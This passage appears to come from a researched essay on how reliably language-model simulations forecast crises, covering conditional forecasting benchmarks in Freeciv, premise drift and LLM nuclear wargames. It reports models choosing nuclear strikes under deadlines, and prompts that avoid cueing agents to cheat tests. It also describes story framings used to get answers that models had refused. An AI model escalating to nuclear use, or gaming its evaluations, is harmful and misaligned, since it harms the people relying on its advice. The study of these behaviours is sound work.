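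Some experiments are less exposed to this problem, because an agent can't work out what to do from the literature alone. In the naming game, pairs of agents from a larger group try to pick the same name, and the group may gradually settle on one. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that models can recognise such games and have learned that they converge. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that this knowledge isn't enough to predict *which* name will win. When asked, the models responded that they were playing a single partner and that the best strategy was to stick with the first name that worked. If they had all done so, different pairs would have stayed with different names and the group would never have agreed. Small minorities committed to another name could also overturn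 an established one, which wouldn't happen if agents were following a script.

Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, is harder to defend. When they asked models about their choices in the game, the answers from most models attributed those choices to published research. Recognition is therefore most dangerous when the literature contains a specific answer. A simulated crisis that closely resembles the Cuban missile crisis has such an answer, because every model's training data includes the fact that the real crisis ended without a war, while a quarrel over fishing rights between two invented countries probably doesn't have one.

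#### The comparison with human volunteers

Psychologists have had the same worry about people since Martin Orne introduced the idea of *demand characteristics*, the cues participants use to work out what a researcher hopes to find. Orne noticed how helpful volunteers were and, according to *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, thought they believed in science and tried to advance it by being a "good subject".

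In people, the effect is usually small. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, revealed the hypothesis to some of their 2,252 participants. In one experiment, people divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. Some read that the researchers expected them to give more than usual, and 57% of them believed the study predicted large gifts, compared with 14% of the control group. But the whole group gave only 35 cents on average, against 32 in the control group, which is not a significant difference. An earlier meta-analysis of mostly in-person studies did find an effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

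People also often fail to guess the hypothesis. In *A fragile effect*, which tested whether imagining the future makes people more willing to wait for money, 15% of participants in one experiment identified the predicted effect. This is a single experiment with different questions, so it isn't a proper benchmark for the models' 65.2%. But none of these human results shows a change nearly as large as a jump from 0% to 83.3%. Hiding the purpose may therefore matter more for some language models than for people.

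#### What hiding the design can cost

Hiding the experiment's design from the model causes a problem that human experiments don't have. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, simulated shoppers who saw one of 40 products at various prices, and compared them with about 1,000 real people. When the prompt gave only the product and its price, a higher price also raised the model's estimates of what the shopper had paid last time and of what rival products cost. Simulated purchases rose with the price before falling, whereas real people bought less as the price went up.

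This is the same confusion between forcing and conditioning, because the researchers had set the price themselves but the model treated it as evidence about the shop. Explaining that the price was random reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60%, depending on the model. The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers' behavior, so the explanation may not account for all of the reduction.

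The audit's Unawareness requirement rules out telling agents the design or the hypothesis. This looks too strict, because Gui and Toubia told the model how they had chosen the price without telling it that sales should fall as the price rose. Other experiments have tested a different kind of disclosure, telling a model that its run will serve as a forecast.

As another remedy, the auditors suggest using models trained only on historical text, which would contain nothing about later experiments. Such a model might be good for testing a theory of conformity, but it would be little help in forecasting next year's election, because its training text would also contain nothing about the parties, the candidates or the internet.

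### When an assigned trait is the question

An instruction that shapes behaviour isn't always a fault. The auditors give the example of a game in which players can contribute to a common fund. Making the agents selfish is the right way to study how selfish people play, but a researcher who makes most of them selfish to study how people in general play has settled the answer in advance. The prompt could be identical in both studies, so a reader has to compare it with the study's claim to tell whether there is a fault.

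Chuang and colleagues reported what their agents did before and after they induced confirmation bias, so readers can see that the fragmentation depended on it. The fake-news simulation had the same bias in its standard prompt, and readers could see its effect only after the auditors removed it.

Suppose the prompt for the border crisis describes one general as reckless. If the general then mobilises without orders, that is hardly a finding, because it restates the description. If the neighbour's ally responds by withdrawing its support, the simulation has produced something that the prompt didn't contain, and a planner can treat it as a possible consequence of having a reckless general. To use a simulated 40% chance of war as a forecast, the planner also needs evidence that the real general is reckless, and about as reckless as the simulated one turned out to be.

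Some designers now check their own prompts for this sort of problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation of AI providers and a regulator, and reviews its design against the six principles. To meet Minimal-Control, its designers kept the words "gaming", "Goodhart" and "exploitability" out of every agent's prompt, so that no agent would read that it might be expected to cheat on a test. This precaution is sensible and easy, but a prompt can reward cheating without mentioning it, and a search for suspicious words won't find that.

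A stronger check is to delete the trait and rerun the simulation with nothing else changed. If war occurs in 40% of runs when the general is described as reckless and in 4% when that description is removed, the designer should report both figures and the deleted sentence.

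## Do language models answer conditional questions accurately?

If a steered simulation is a way of asking a model a conditional question, it can be no more accurate than the model's conditional answers. On ordinary questions, the best models now forecast about as well as the best people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). Conditional questions are harder to test, and models have done much worse on them so far.

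### Learning that something happened and making it happen

Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that the right answer could be yes even if Democrats do the economy no harm, because their victory could be evidence that the economy was already bad. A bad economy might turn voters against a Republican president, help the Democrats win, and then continue into 2027.

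An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the economy is bad by election day, and the Democrats win 70% of the time if it is bad and 30% of the time if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy stays bad with probability 60% and a good one turns bad with probability 20%. The chance of a bad economy in 2027 is then 44% after a Democratic win and 29% after a Republican one, even though the winner has no effect on the economy. If a coin toss decided the election, the chance would be 36% whichever party won.

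The usual notation for the two quantities is $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of $Y$ on learning that $X$ happened, and $P(Y \mid \operatorname{do}(X))$, the probability of $Y$ if somebody makes $X$ happen. A forecaster can get from one to the other with enough conditional forecasts:

$$P(Y \mid \operatorname{do}(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\, P(z)$$

Here $z$ stands for the state of the economy before the election. The formula weights the forecasts for a bad and a good economy by how likely each was before the result was known, which gives $0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.36$. Alexander suggests having AI forecasters do this with many background variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to work through but feasible for a model. The result is right only if the variables cover everything that affects both the election and the economy,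 and if the model's conditional forecasts are accurate.

Simulations need both kinds of answer. If a planner asks how a war would start, the model should use the war as evidence to revise its account of the months before, but if the planner asks what a blockade would do, the model should add the blockade and leave the past unchanged. The model that Gui and Toubia used to simulate shoppers, described earlier, confused these two tasks.

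Real events are a poor test of either kind. *Predict P(A|B) & P(A|B') With New Conditional Pairs*, from the forecasting site Metaculus, gives an example in which users put the chance of a decline at Alphabet, Google's parent company, at 56% if the search engine Bing reached a 5% market share and 44% if it didn't. Only one of those forecasts can be scored, because Bing either reaches 5% or doesn't. When the condition is a rare event, the scored forecast is nearly always the less interesting one, which assumes the event doesn't happen.

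People use models for such questions anyway. *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions* describes using stories to get GPT-4o to make forecasts conditional on an election result. A smaller version of the model gave differences in the same direction, while Claude and Gemini refused to answer. The author, who runs a nonprofit that simulates economic policies, knew of no study that had checked such forecasts against events. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a commercial service that forecasts both branches of a condition together to keep them consistent, since separate runs might not be, though consistent forecasts can still both be wrong.

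### The Forecasting Research Institute's tests

About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions and found that the models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Alexander, who had talked to people at the institute, gives no scores but writes that the models didn't seem to fully understand what a conditional question was.

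Models have improved since then. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model on ordinary questions, against 0.081 for elite human forecasters. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Models have since closed the gap with elite forecasters on ordinary questions, so the gap on conditional questions may have shrunk too. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement and think models still trail the top human forecasters on conditionals. They are preparing a benchmark that should give a better measure within months.

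To test causal questions, the institute uses *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which civilisations found cities, trade and fight. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on, which they cannot do with an election. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns, up to turn 270. In two pilots, they then edited the saved game, either switching one civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. For each of the nine models, telling it about the edit moved its forecasts closer, on average, to what happened in the edited game.

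Claude Opus 4.5 did less well in a separate check. When the researchers added a condition that changed nothing, the model's Brier score hardly moved (0.165, compared with 0.169 without it). With the real switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, much worse than answering 50% every time. So the model can handle conditional wording but still be confused by the content of the condition. This is hard to reconcile with the gains of the other nine models, though part of the rise may have occurred because the edited game was harder to predict. Lee and colleagues present the pilots as a demonstration, not a full benchmark.

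### Eleven kinds of edit, and a placebo

The most thorough test so far also uses Freeciv. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, built 475 game worlds and edited them in eleven ways, for example by changing a treasury, a city, a civilisation's attitude to its neighbours or the frequency of disasters. From each suitable saved game they played one branch with the edit, one without it, and one with a placebo, an edit too small or too irrelevant to matter. Eleven language models forecast quantities such as military strength with and without the edit. The researchers then compared the predicted effect $\hat{d}$ with the effect $d$ that appeared in the game:

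$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum |\hat{d} - d|}{\sum |d|}$$

If an edit gives a civilisation two extra cities, a model that predicts two extra cities scores 1, one that predicts no change scores 0, and one that predicts five extra cities scores −0.5, even though it got the direction right.

In the main setting, where models could see reports on every civilisation, all eleven scored below zero. A user would have made smaller errors by assuming that the edits did nothing than by relying on any of the models' answers. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, and nine of the others scored below −0.3.

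Most of the models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance but got its size wrong, mainly by overestimating it. They changed their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real edits, and between 17% and 35% of the predictions with the right direction were more than twice as large as the actual effect. This suggests that a rumour or ultimatum injected into a simulation may cause a dramatic reaction partly because the prompt mentions it.

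Skill at ordinary forecasting was a poor guide to skill at answering conditional questions. GLM-5.3 made the best ordinary forecasts of quantities but was worse than most of the models at predicting the direction of an edit's effect. In a smaller study, a model playing Freeciv made better plans with advice from GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 than by reviewing its own plans. Advice from Kimi K3 did not produce this improvement, although Kimi was the better ordinary forecaster. That study had only four advisers, so its result is weak evidence at most.

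The test was hard for two reasons. Reloading a game changes its random numbers, so part of every measured effect is luck, and Li and colleagues estimate that even a forecaster with complete knowledge of the game would score only about +0.39. The models also had to work out a game's mechanics largely from reports. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a manual of the rules, patterns from other games and a set of tools, its score rose from −0.60 to +0.13. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from not knowing how cause and effect work in Freeciv, which a manual can explain, but no comparable manual exists for a border crisis.

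The study also checked the intermediate steps, which matter to a planner who wants to know how a war would develop. Five models predicted intermediate states of the game before giving a final answer. In between 4.7% and 9.5% of their predictions, the final answer was more accurate than a simple trend but the intermediate states were not.

### Working backwards to a hidden cause

All these edits go from a cause to its effects. Conditioning a simulation on a war also requires inferring from the war what must have been happening beforehand.

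In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of inference with short computer programs. One program takes a number $x$ and a hidden whole number $r$ between 2 and 8. If $x$ is above 15, the program returns $x + r$ when $r$ is below 5 and $r \times x$ otherwise. If $x$ is 15 or less, it returns $r - x$. Suppose $x$ was 20 and the program returned 23. What would it have returned for $x = 10$?

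The hidden number must have been 3, because any $r$ of 5 or more would have given at least 100. The answer is therefore $3 - 10 = -7$. In an easier version of each problem, the researchers revealed $r$, so the model only had to do the last calculation. Accuracy was 25% to 40% lower when models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet had to infer $r$. They could run the program well enough, but they consistently failed to work out the hidden number from the observed result.

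A model that continues from "war broke out on 3 June" has the same task, with the general's intentions in place of $r$. If it skips the inference, it will place a war after an ordinary spring, much as a director does by forcing one. Models showed a similar weakness in Freeciv. When Li and colleagues asked them to rank civilisations by hidden traits such as aggression, the best model scored 0.23, where 0 is chance and 0.66 is roughly the highest score possible from the evidence.

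The weakness may not last. Vashishtha and colleagues trained small models by rewarding correct answers to questions about such programs, which improved their answers on unfamiliar programs and on word problems with a hidden cost. The commercial models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones are much stronger at code and mathematics. Unlike a question about a program, which has a definite answer, a question about a war may have several, because different intentions could explain the same war.

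### Sliding back to the known world

Models can also accept a condition at first and contradict it later. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Earlier studies had found that models often return to real-world facts when a premise contradicts those facts, and Wang and colleagues found this "premise drift" in the long answers too. For example, an answer about a world without smartphones drifts if it later has people ordering taxis through an app. Similarly, a simulated crisis could close a strait in the first week and have tankers pass through it in the fourth, when it is still supposed to be closed.

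Nobody can check what would have happened without smartphones, so the researchers scored the explanations. Another model, GPT-5.4, split each answer into causal links, judged whether the text supported each link, and graded the answer against requirements written for that question. GPT-5.5 got the highest combined score, 64.62 out of 100, and the other five models scored between 52 and 59. In science and technology, 73% of GPT-5.5's links passed, compared with 57% in history and society.

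These scores measure whether an explanation is coherent, and a coherent explanation can still be wrong about what would have happened. The judge also came from the same company as the winner. Still, an answer that abandons the question's premise can't be a good one. Conditions about the future should cause less drift than conditions that contradict history, because no known fact rules out, for example, a war next June. But the model's training data contains far more about the peaceful present than about that war, and a long simulation has many chances to abandon the premise.

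### Stories set in the future

A steered simulation is usually a story, so it matters whether telling a story helps or harms a forecast. Two studies reached opposite conclusions.

In 2023, Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about events of 2022. The models' training data officially ended in September 2021. One prompt asked directly which nominee was most likely to win an Oscar. The other asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two assistants with separate accounts entered each prompt 50 times. GPT-4 named the eventual winner in these shares of the 100 trials:

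| Award and winner | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Actor, Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Actor, Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting Actress, Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Actress, Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Picture, *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

The older GPT-3.5 gained much less in some categories. In its stories, J. K. Simmons won the Supporting Actor award 83 times and Kotsur won it twice.

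GPT-4 refused every direct request for inflation figures. It gave monthly figures when asked for a scene in which Jerome Powell, then head of the American central bank, looks back on the year in a speech. Those figures were closer to what households had said they expected in a survey than to actual inflation. When an unnamed economics professor gave the speech instead, the figures were mostly wrong. In the test closest to a conditional forecast, Pham and Cunningham first told the model that Russia had invaded Ukraine. With that true information, Powell's inflation figures became lower and less accurate, although a war involving a major oil and gas exporter is normally a reason to expect higher prices.

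*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) reports a larger comparison, using twelve models and 464 Metaculus questions about the second half of 2024. Each model received summaries of up to 30 news articles per question. The direct prompt told the model that it was an expert forecaster and asked it to weigh the evidence, give a range and then settle on a probability. The story prompt included the same news but asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the answer. Lu took the median of five answers to each question.

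Stories made most of the models less accurate. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3, the best direct forecaster, rose from 0.135 to 0.199, and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 0.195 to 0.242. GPT-4o's score hardly changed. One large Qwen model did slightly better with stories, but the difference was well within the sampling error.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from refusals. For Best Actor, GPT-4 declined to answer the direct question in almost half the trials and named several people in another 26. Only 26 trials produced a single name, and 19 of those (73%) named Will Smith. The story's 97% is a much smaller improvement over 73% than the table suggests. Lu's direct prompt got ordinary answers to nearly all its questions, so there were few refusals for a story to get around.

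The two studies also used different scores. Pham and Cunningham counted how often the model named the winner, which rewards picking the favourite every time. Lu used the Brier score, which penalises overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 100% can expect 0.30. A story has to announce a winner, and Lu stressed in the prompt that the two experts are never wrong, because otherwise the model sometimes described them sighing over a failed prediction. This wording may well have made the answers overconfident.

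GPT-4 might also have learned some of the answers in training. Pham and Cunningham checked that it couldn't name lottery numbers or basketball champions from 2022, so it probably lacked broad knowledge of that year, but later training could still have added scattered facts. Eliseev and Seleznev, in *Fake Date Tests*, designed tests for this "lookahead bias" because economists often judge models on years that their training data cover. The results may also depend on the subject. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that accuracy on events after the cutoff varied sharply with the domain and the framing of the prompt, and five Oscars from a single year are a narrow sample.

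Lu's result deserves more weight because Lu used far more questions, included the same news in both prompts and scored probabilities properly. The result applies to one kind of script and to models that are now old. But someone who wants a probability from a model has no good reason to ask for it inside a story.

### What a theory of history changes

A story can also bring in a theory of how the world works. Ljubiša Bojić's study, *Does the story you hand an AI decide its answer?*, collected 600 forecasts from two language models about the collapse of 20 invented nations. The models made forecasts using plain reasoning and using four rival theories of history.

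The theories shifted the probabilities but left the order of the nations almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.98. Seven answers flipped toward collapse and none flipped away from it. The correlation can be this high even when the probabilities have large errors. If a gloomy theory added 15 percentage points to every nation's risk, the correlation would be 1, but a nation with a 5% risk would appear to have a 20% risk.

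If this holds more widely, a planner could use a tilted simulation to decide which of two borders to reinforce first, but not whether the risk at either one justifies the cost. But the study used invented nations, so there are no real outcomes to check the rankings against. And while a theory of history applies to every nation alike, a condition such as "talks have failed" affects some countries far more than others, so it could also change their ranking.

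### A test that would settle it

The first view depends on models giving the right account of how an outcome came about, given that it did, and none of these experiments quite tests that. Freeciv could be used to test it. Lee and colleagues propose replaying the same saved game many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often an event occurs. They also describe collecting conditional questions from a large set of unedited games, though their first release includes no such questions.

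Suppose researchers replayed one saved game 25,000 times, and a capital fell in 1,000 of the replays (4%). They could count how many of those 1,000 games had a treaty collapse before the capital fell. If the numbers matched the earlier border crisis, the treaty would have collapsed in 75% of them, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 20% of all the games. The researchers would then give a language model the opening position and ask it twice how likely it was that the treaty had collapsed. They would first tell it that the capital fell in normal play, and the second time that they had edited the game to hand the capital to the enemy.

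The right answers would be 75% and 20%. A model that gave roughly these answers across many games and kinds of event would have shown that it can distinguish learning that an event happened from making it happen. A model that gave 20% both times would be writing forced wars even when asked to condition on a war, and one that gave 75% both times would be inferring causes for wars that the researchers had inserted. The researchers could also compare whole runs with the replays, as a designer can in the border crisis, since a model might answer the question correctly and still write the story badly. They would need to repeat these tests for events that happen once in a thousand games.

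Success in Freeciv would not show that models can answer conditional questions accurately about real crises, which have no rulebook and far less predictable players. To test that, researchers would have to collect hundreds of conditional forecasts, wait for some of the conditions to come true, and check whether the models score about as well on those forecasts as on ordinary questions of similar difficulty.

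## How far do goals, deadlines and disclosed purposes decide the result?

A designer can strongly influence how a simulation ends without specifying the ending, by giving an agent a goal, setting a deadline for reaching it, or mentioning what the results are for. The evidence on goals and deadlines comes mostly from nuclear wargames, and the best evidence on disclosed purposes comes from research on the stock market.

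### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total. One state had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a much larger army and a leader whose profile included a high tolerance for risk.

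A turn goes like this:

1. Each model assesses the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicts the opponent's next action.
3. It announces an intention and privately chooses an action, which need not match the announcement.
4. The program reveals both actions at once and moves territory toward the side with the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap.

The models choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. The program gives each action a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models see only a description in words. A side wins outright if its territorial lead reaches 5 points. Otherwise, the side that is ahead at the end wins.

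Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, which the models knew about. The wins below don't include those from games that a model played against itself.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action value without a deadline | Average action value with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 78 | 200 |
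| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 183 | 180 |

Claude's and GPT-5.2's win rates both changed sharply with a deadline, but only GPT-5.2 played very differently. Claude was about as aggressive with a deadline as without one, and three of its four losses were to GPT-5.2, which it had beaten every time without a deadline. Because the main change was in GPT-5.2's play, looking only at Claude's results could give the false impression that deadlines make Claude play badly.

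GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. In a 15-turn contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that it had no more turns in which to recover, ordered a limited nuclear strike, and won.

A deadline can have this effect without changing a player's attitude to war. Suppose a nuclear strike would give the losing side a 30% chance of winning, while patient play with many turns left would give it 40%. A player that cares only about winning will wait. On the last turn, patient play gives it no chance, so it will strike. But this can't fully explain GPT-5.2's behaviour, because without a deadline it played patiently and lost every game against another model. Payne suggests that training on human feedback made it reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance.

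Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six wins came in games with deadlines. If the wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, this would happen about 3% of the time. That is decent evidence that something about the deadline games suited GPT-5.2, but it may not have been the deadline, because those games also had different stories. In one, the prompt told each leader that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the leader's government was threatened with destruction, and the prompt advised that "all options must be considered". The games without deadlines were about keeping allies and about a rising power challenging a declining one.

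Payne concedes that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. In earlier rounds, GPT-5.2 played the first-strike story without an enforced deadline and still tended to de-escalate, which suggests that the deadline mattered. However, Payne gives no counts for those rounds.

### Rules that reward escalation

The scoring favours escalation even without a deadline. Territory moves toward whichever side chose the more escalatory action, so a leader who concedes loses ground unless the opponent concedes at least as much. No model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions. The mildest action they chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

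Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in. A simpler explanation is that mild actions lost ground under the scoring. The models never saw the numerical values, but they could see past actions and the territorial balance, so they could have learned this. A version in which a concession sometimes helped the side that made it, as concessions do in real crises, would show whether the models are unable to make one.

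Under another rule, the program counts a threat to destroy cities as an ordinary nuclear threat, with a value of 350 instead of 850 or 950, until one side has used a tactical nuclear weapon. Payne included this rule because threats become more credible once a state has shown that it will act. That is a reasonable theory of deterrence, but the rule creates an incentive to use a tactical weapon for any model that takes it into account. At least one side used one in 95% of the games, but because of this incentive, the figure isn't independent evidence that leaders in a crisis would find such weapons useful.

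Accidents in the games can also only escalate a conflict. Each action at the nuclear level has a 5% to 15% chance of turning into one that is one to three steps higher on the menu. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. A state reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen an action one step below all-out war in one game and three steps below in the other, and an accident raised it to all-out war. Real accidents can also prevent attacks, for example when an order doesn't arrive or a missile fails to launch. An estimate of the risk of all-out war based on these three events would largely reflect the accident rule.

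Still, games with the same rules could turn out very differently. In the scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a game that lasted 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played both sides of the same scenario, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Since the rules and story were the same, the difference must come from the models or from chance.

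Comparing models was a large part of the study's purpose. In *Shall we play a game?*, a post announcing the study, Payne (2026) describes an interest in both what the models did and why. Slanted rules do much less harm to a comparison than to a forecast, because every model plays under the same rules, whereas a forecast has to get the frequency of nuclear use itself right.

### Crises that ended without nuclear use

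League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected their AI players to escalate as Payne's had. In their border wargame, the AIs playing the two states, Red and Blue, described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. At first, they also set their own goals.

In the original set-up, the two states demonstrated nuclear weapons without using them on each other, and they avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red some new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

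They ran each set-up only a few times. If they ran each one three times, six games passed without nuclear use before Red received its goal. If Payne's 95% rate applied to every wargame between AI players, the chance of that would be about one in 64 million. Six games are therefore enough to show that near-universal nuclear use doesn't carry over to every design, but they can't establish that nuclear use is rare, since they would be consistent with a true rate as high as 39%.

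League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions, but they say that their few runs "cannot distinguish between these explanations". Their set-up differed from Payne's in at least two ways, because it specified no goals and allowed free-form moves, and they don't know which difference mattered. Their own wargame suggests that the goal mattered, because by their account the goal was what they changed before nuclear weapons were used, but it would take many more runs to be confident of this.

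Payne's prompts came close to ordering states to win on their own terms. One state in each game was the aggressor, and the prompts told a rising power that this was its moment to challenge the established order. In explaining a threat against enemy cities, Claude cited its "role as aggressor" and an instruction that the opportunity might not come again.

Red's goal didn't mention nuclear weapons, so their use didn't just repeat the prompt. But as with the reckless general in the border crisis, the result can support a forecast only if the real government is as unwilling to compromise as Red was.

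### The explanation from training data

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute escalation to the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and far fewer texts explain how to calm a conflict or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. They mostly voice their doubts in private meetings, which add little to the training data. A model trained on this material would overestimate how readily leaders use nuclear weapons.

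A model could plausibly import the logic of Cold War strategy into an invented crisis, since a model has clearly followed the historical record in another simulation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened in the game up to then. Panda and Reddie admit, however, that it is hard to know how models weigh such influences.

But training data alone can't explain the results. Companies train their models on broadly similar public writing, yet GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved very differently in the same scenario. GPT-5.2 also behaved differently when it faced a deadline, although its training data was the same. Perhaps a deadline or an uncompromising goal makes a crisis look more like the ones in the strategic literature, so the model draws more heavily on that literature. In that case, the simulation's design and the training data would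 both be causes.

Panda and Reddie also argue that games between AI players provide data on AI models, not on the human judgment that wargames exist to study. This is the more serious objection for forecasting, because even if somebody found and removed the exact cause of the escalation, nobody would know whether the models' remaining behaviour matched that of human leaders.

### Turning escalation up and down

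In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried to reduce escalation. They adapted a 2024 wargame by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which eight countries choose from 27 kinds of action over 14 simulated days. Each action has a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Mistral-7B, a small open model, played every country, and they ran each version of the game ten times.

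| Change to the game | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Short summary of research on escalation | not given | 8% |
| Private notes on balancing aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature lowered to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Private notes on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking for notes on de-escalation cut the score from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear actions disappeared from those runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. The result is encouraging for an adviser that is meant to be cautious, but in a simulation meant to show what countries would do, the request just steers the outcome toward peace. Nobody has a record of real crises that would show which score is closer to the truth.

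Lowering the temperature cut the score by nearly half with the prompt unchanged. This result is more awkward because every simulation needs a temperature, and whoever chooses it may not think of it as a decision about war. Part of the reason for the drop may be that the scores are lopsided, so a random draw can raise the average far more than it can lower it.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested wording more systematically in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios and asked each model to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Some versions of each scenario added sentences that said the situation endangered the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response.

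These sentences significantly increased the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use for three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five showed no significant change. The choice of country mattered more. The models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be realistic, since countries have different nuclear policies and the models often referred to them. But replacing "Country A" with a real name is still a larger change to the simulation than adding a sentence about national survival.

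All eight models, including GPT-5.2, recommended actual nuclear use less than 2% of the time. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn, it would use them in about 20% of games lasting 11 turns, the average length of Payne's deadline games. Yet GPT-5.2 used them in all eight of its deadline games. The comparison is rough, because a single question doesn't put a model in a losing position that gets worse every turn. But it is a strong reason not to treat a model's "rate of nuclear use" as a fixed trait.

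Jensen and colleagues also checked whether a menu of options distorts the models' answers. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time. Across all the policy areas in the benchmark, the alternatives they proposed mostly combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. For 70% of these alternatives, at least one of two expert reviewers found a match with the option that the same model had usually chosen before. This suggests that a menu leaves out some conditional offers without radically changing a model's choices. Leaving them out could still matter in a long crisis, which a conditional offer might end.

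A single game is weak evidence about any of these effects. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of those prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

### Separating the design from the model

League and Dawson propose an experiment that would help, using one scenario and one fixed version of one model so that a company's update can't alter the results halfway through. Players write their own moves in half the games and choose from a menu in the other half. Within each half, they set their own goals in some games and are given a goal in the others. A few hundred runs would be enough.

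The possible explanations predict different results. With invented figures for the share of games that include nuclear use, they might look like this:

| If escalation comes from | Free-form, own goals | Free-form, given goal | Menu, own goals | Menu, given goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 5% | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| The menu | 5% | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| The model's disposition | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

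With 100 games of each kind, the standard error of each percentage would be at most 5 points, small enough to tell these patterns apart. A mixture of them is more likely than any single pattern, and the experiment could detect that too. For example, a given goal might lead to nuclear use only when the players had a menu.

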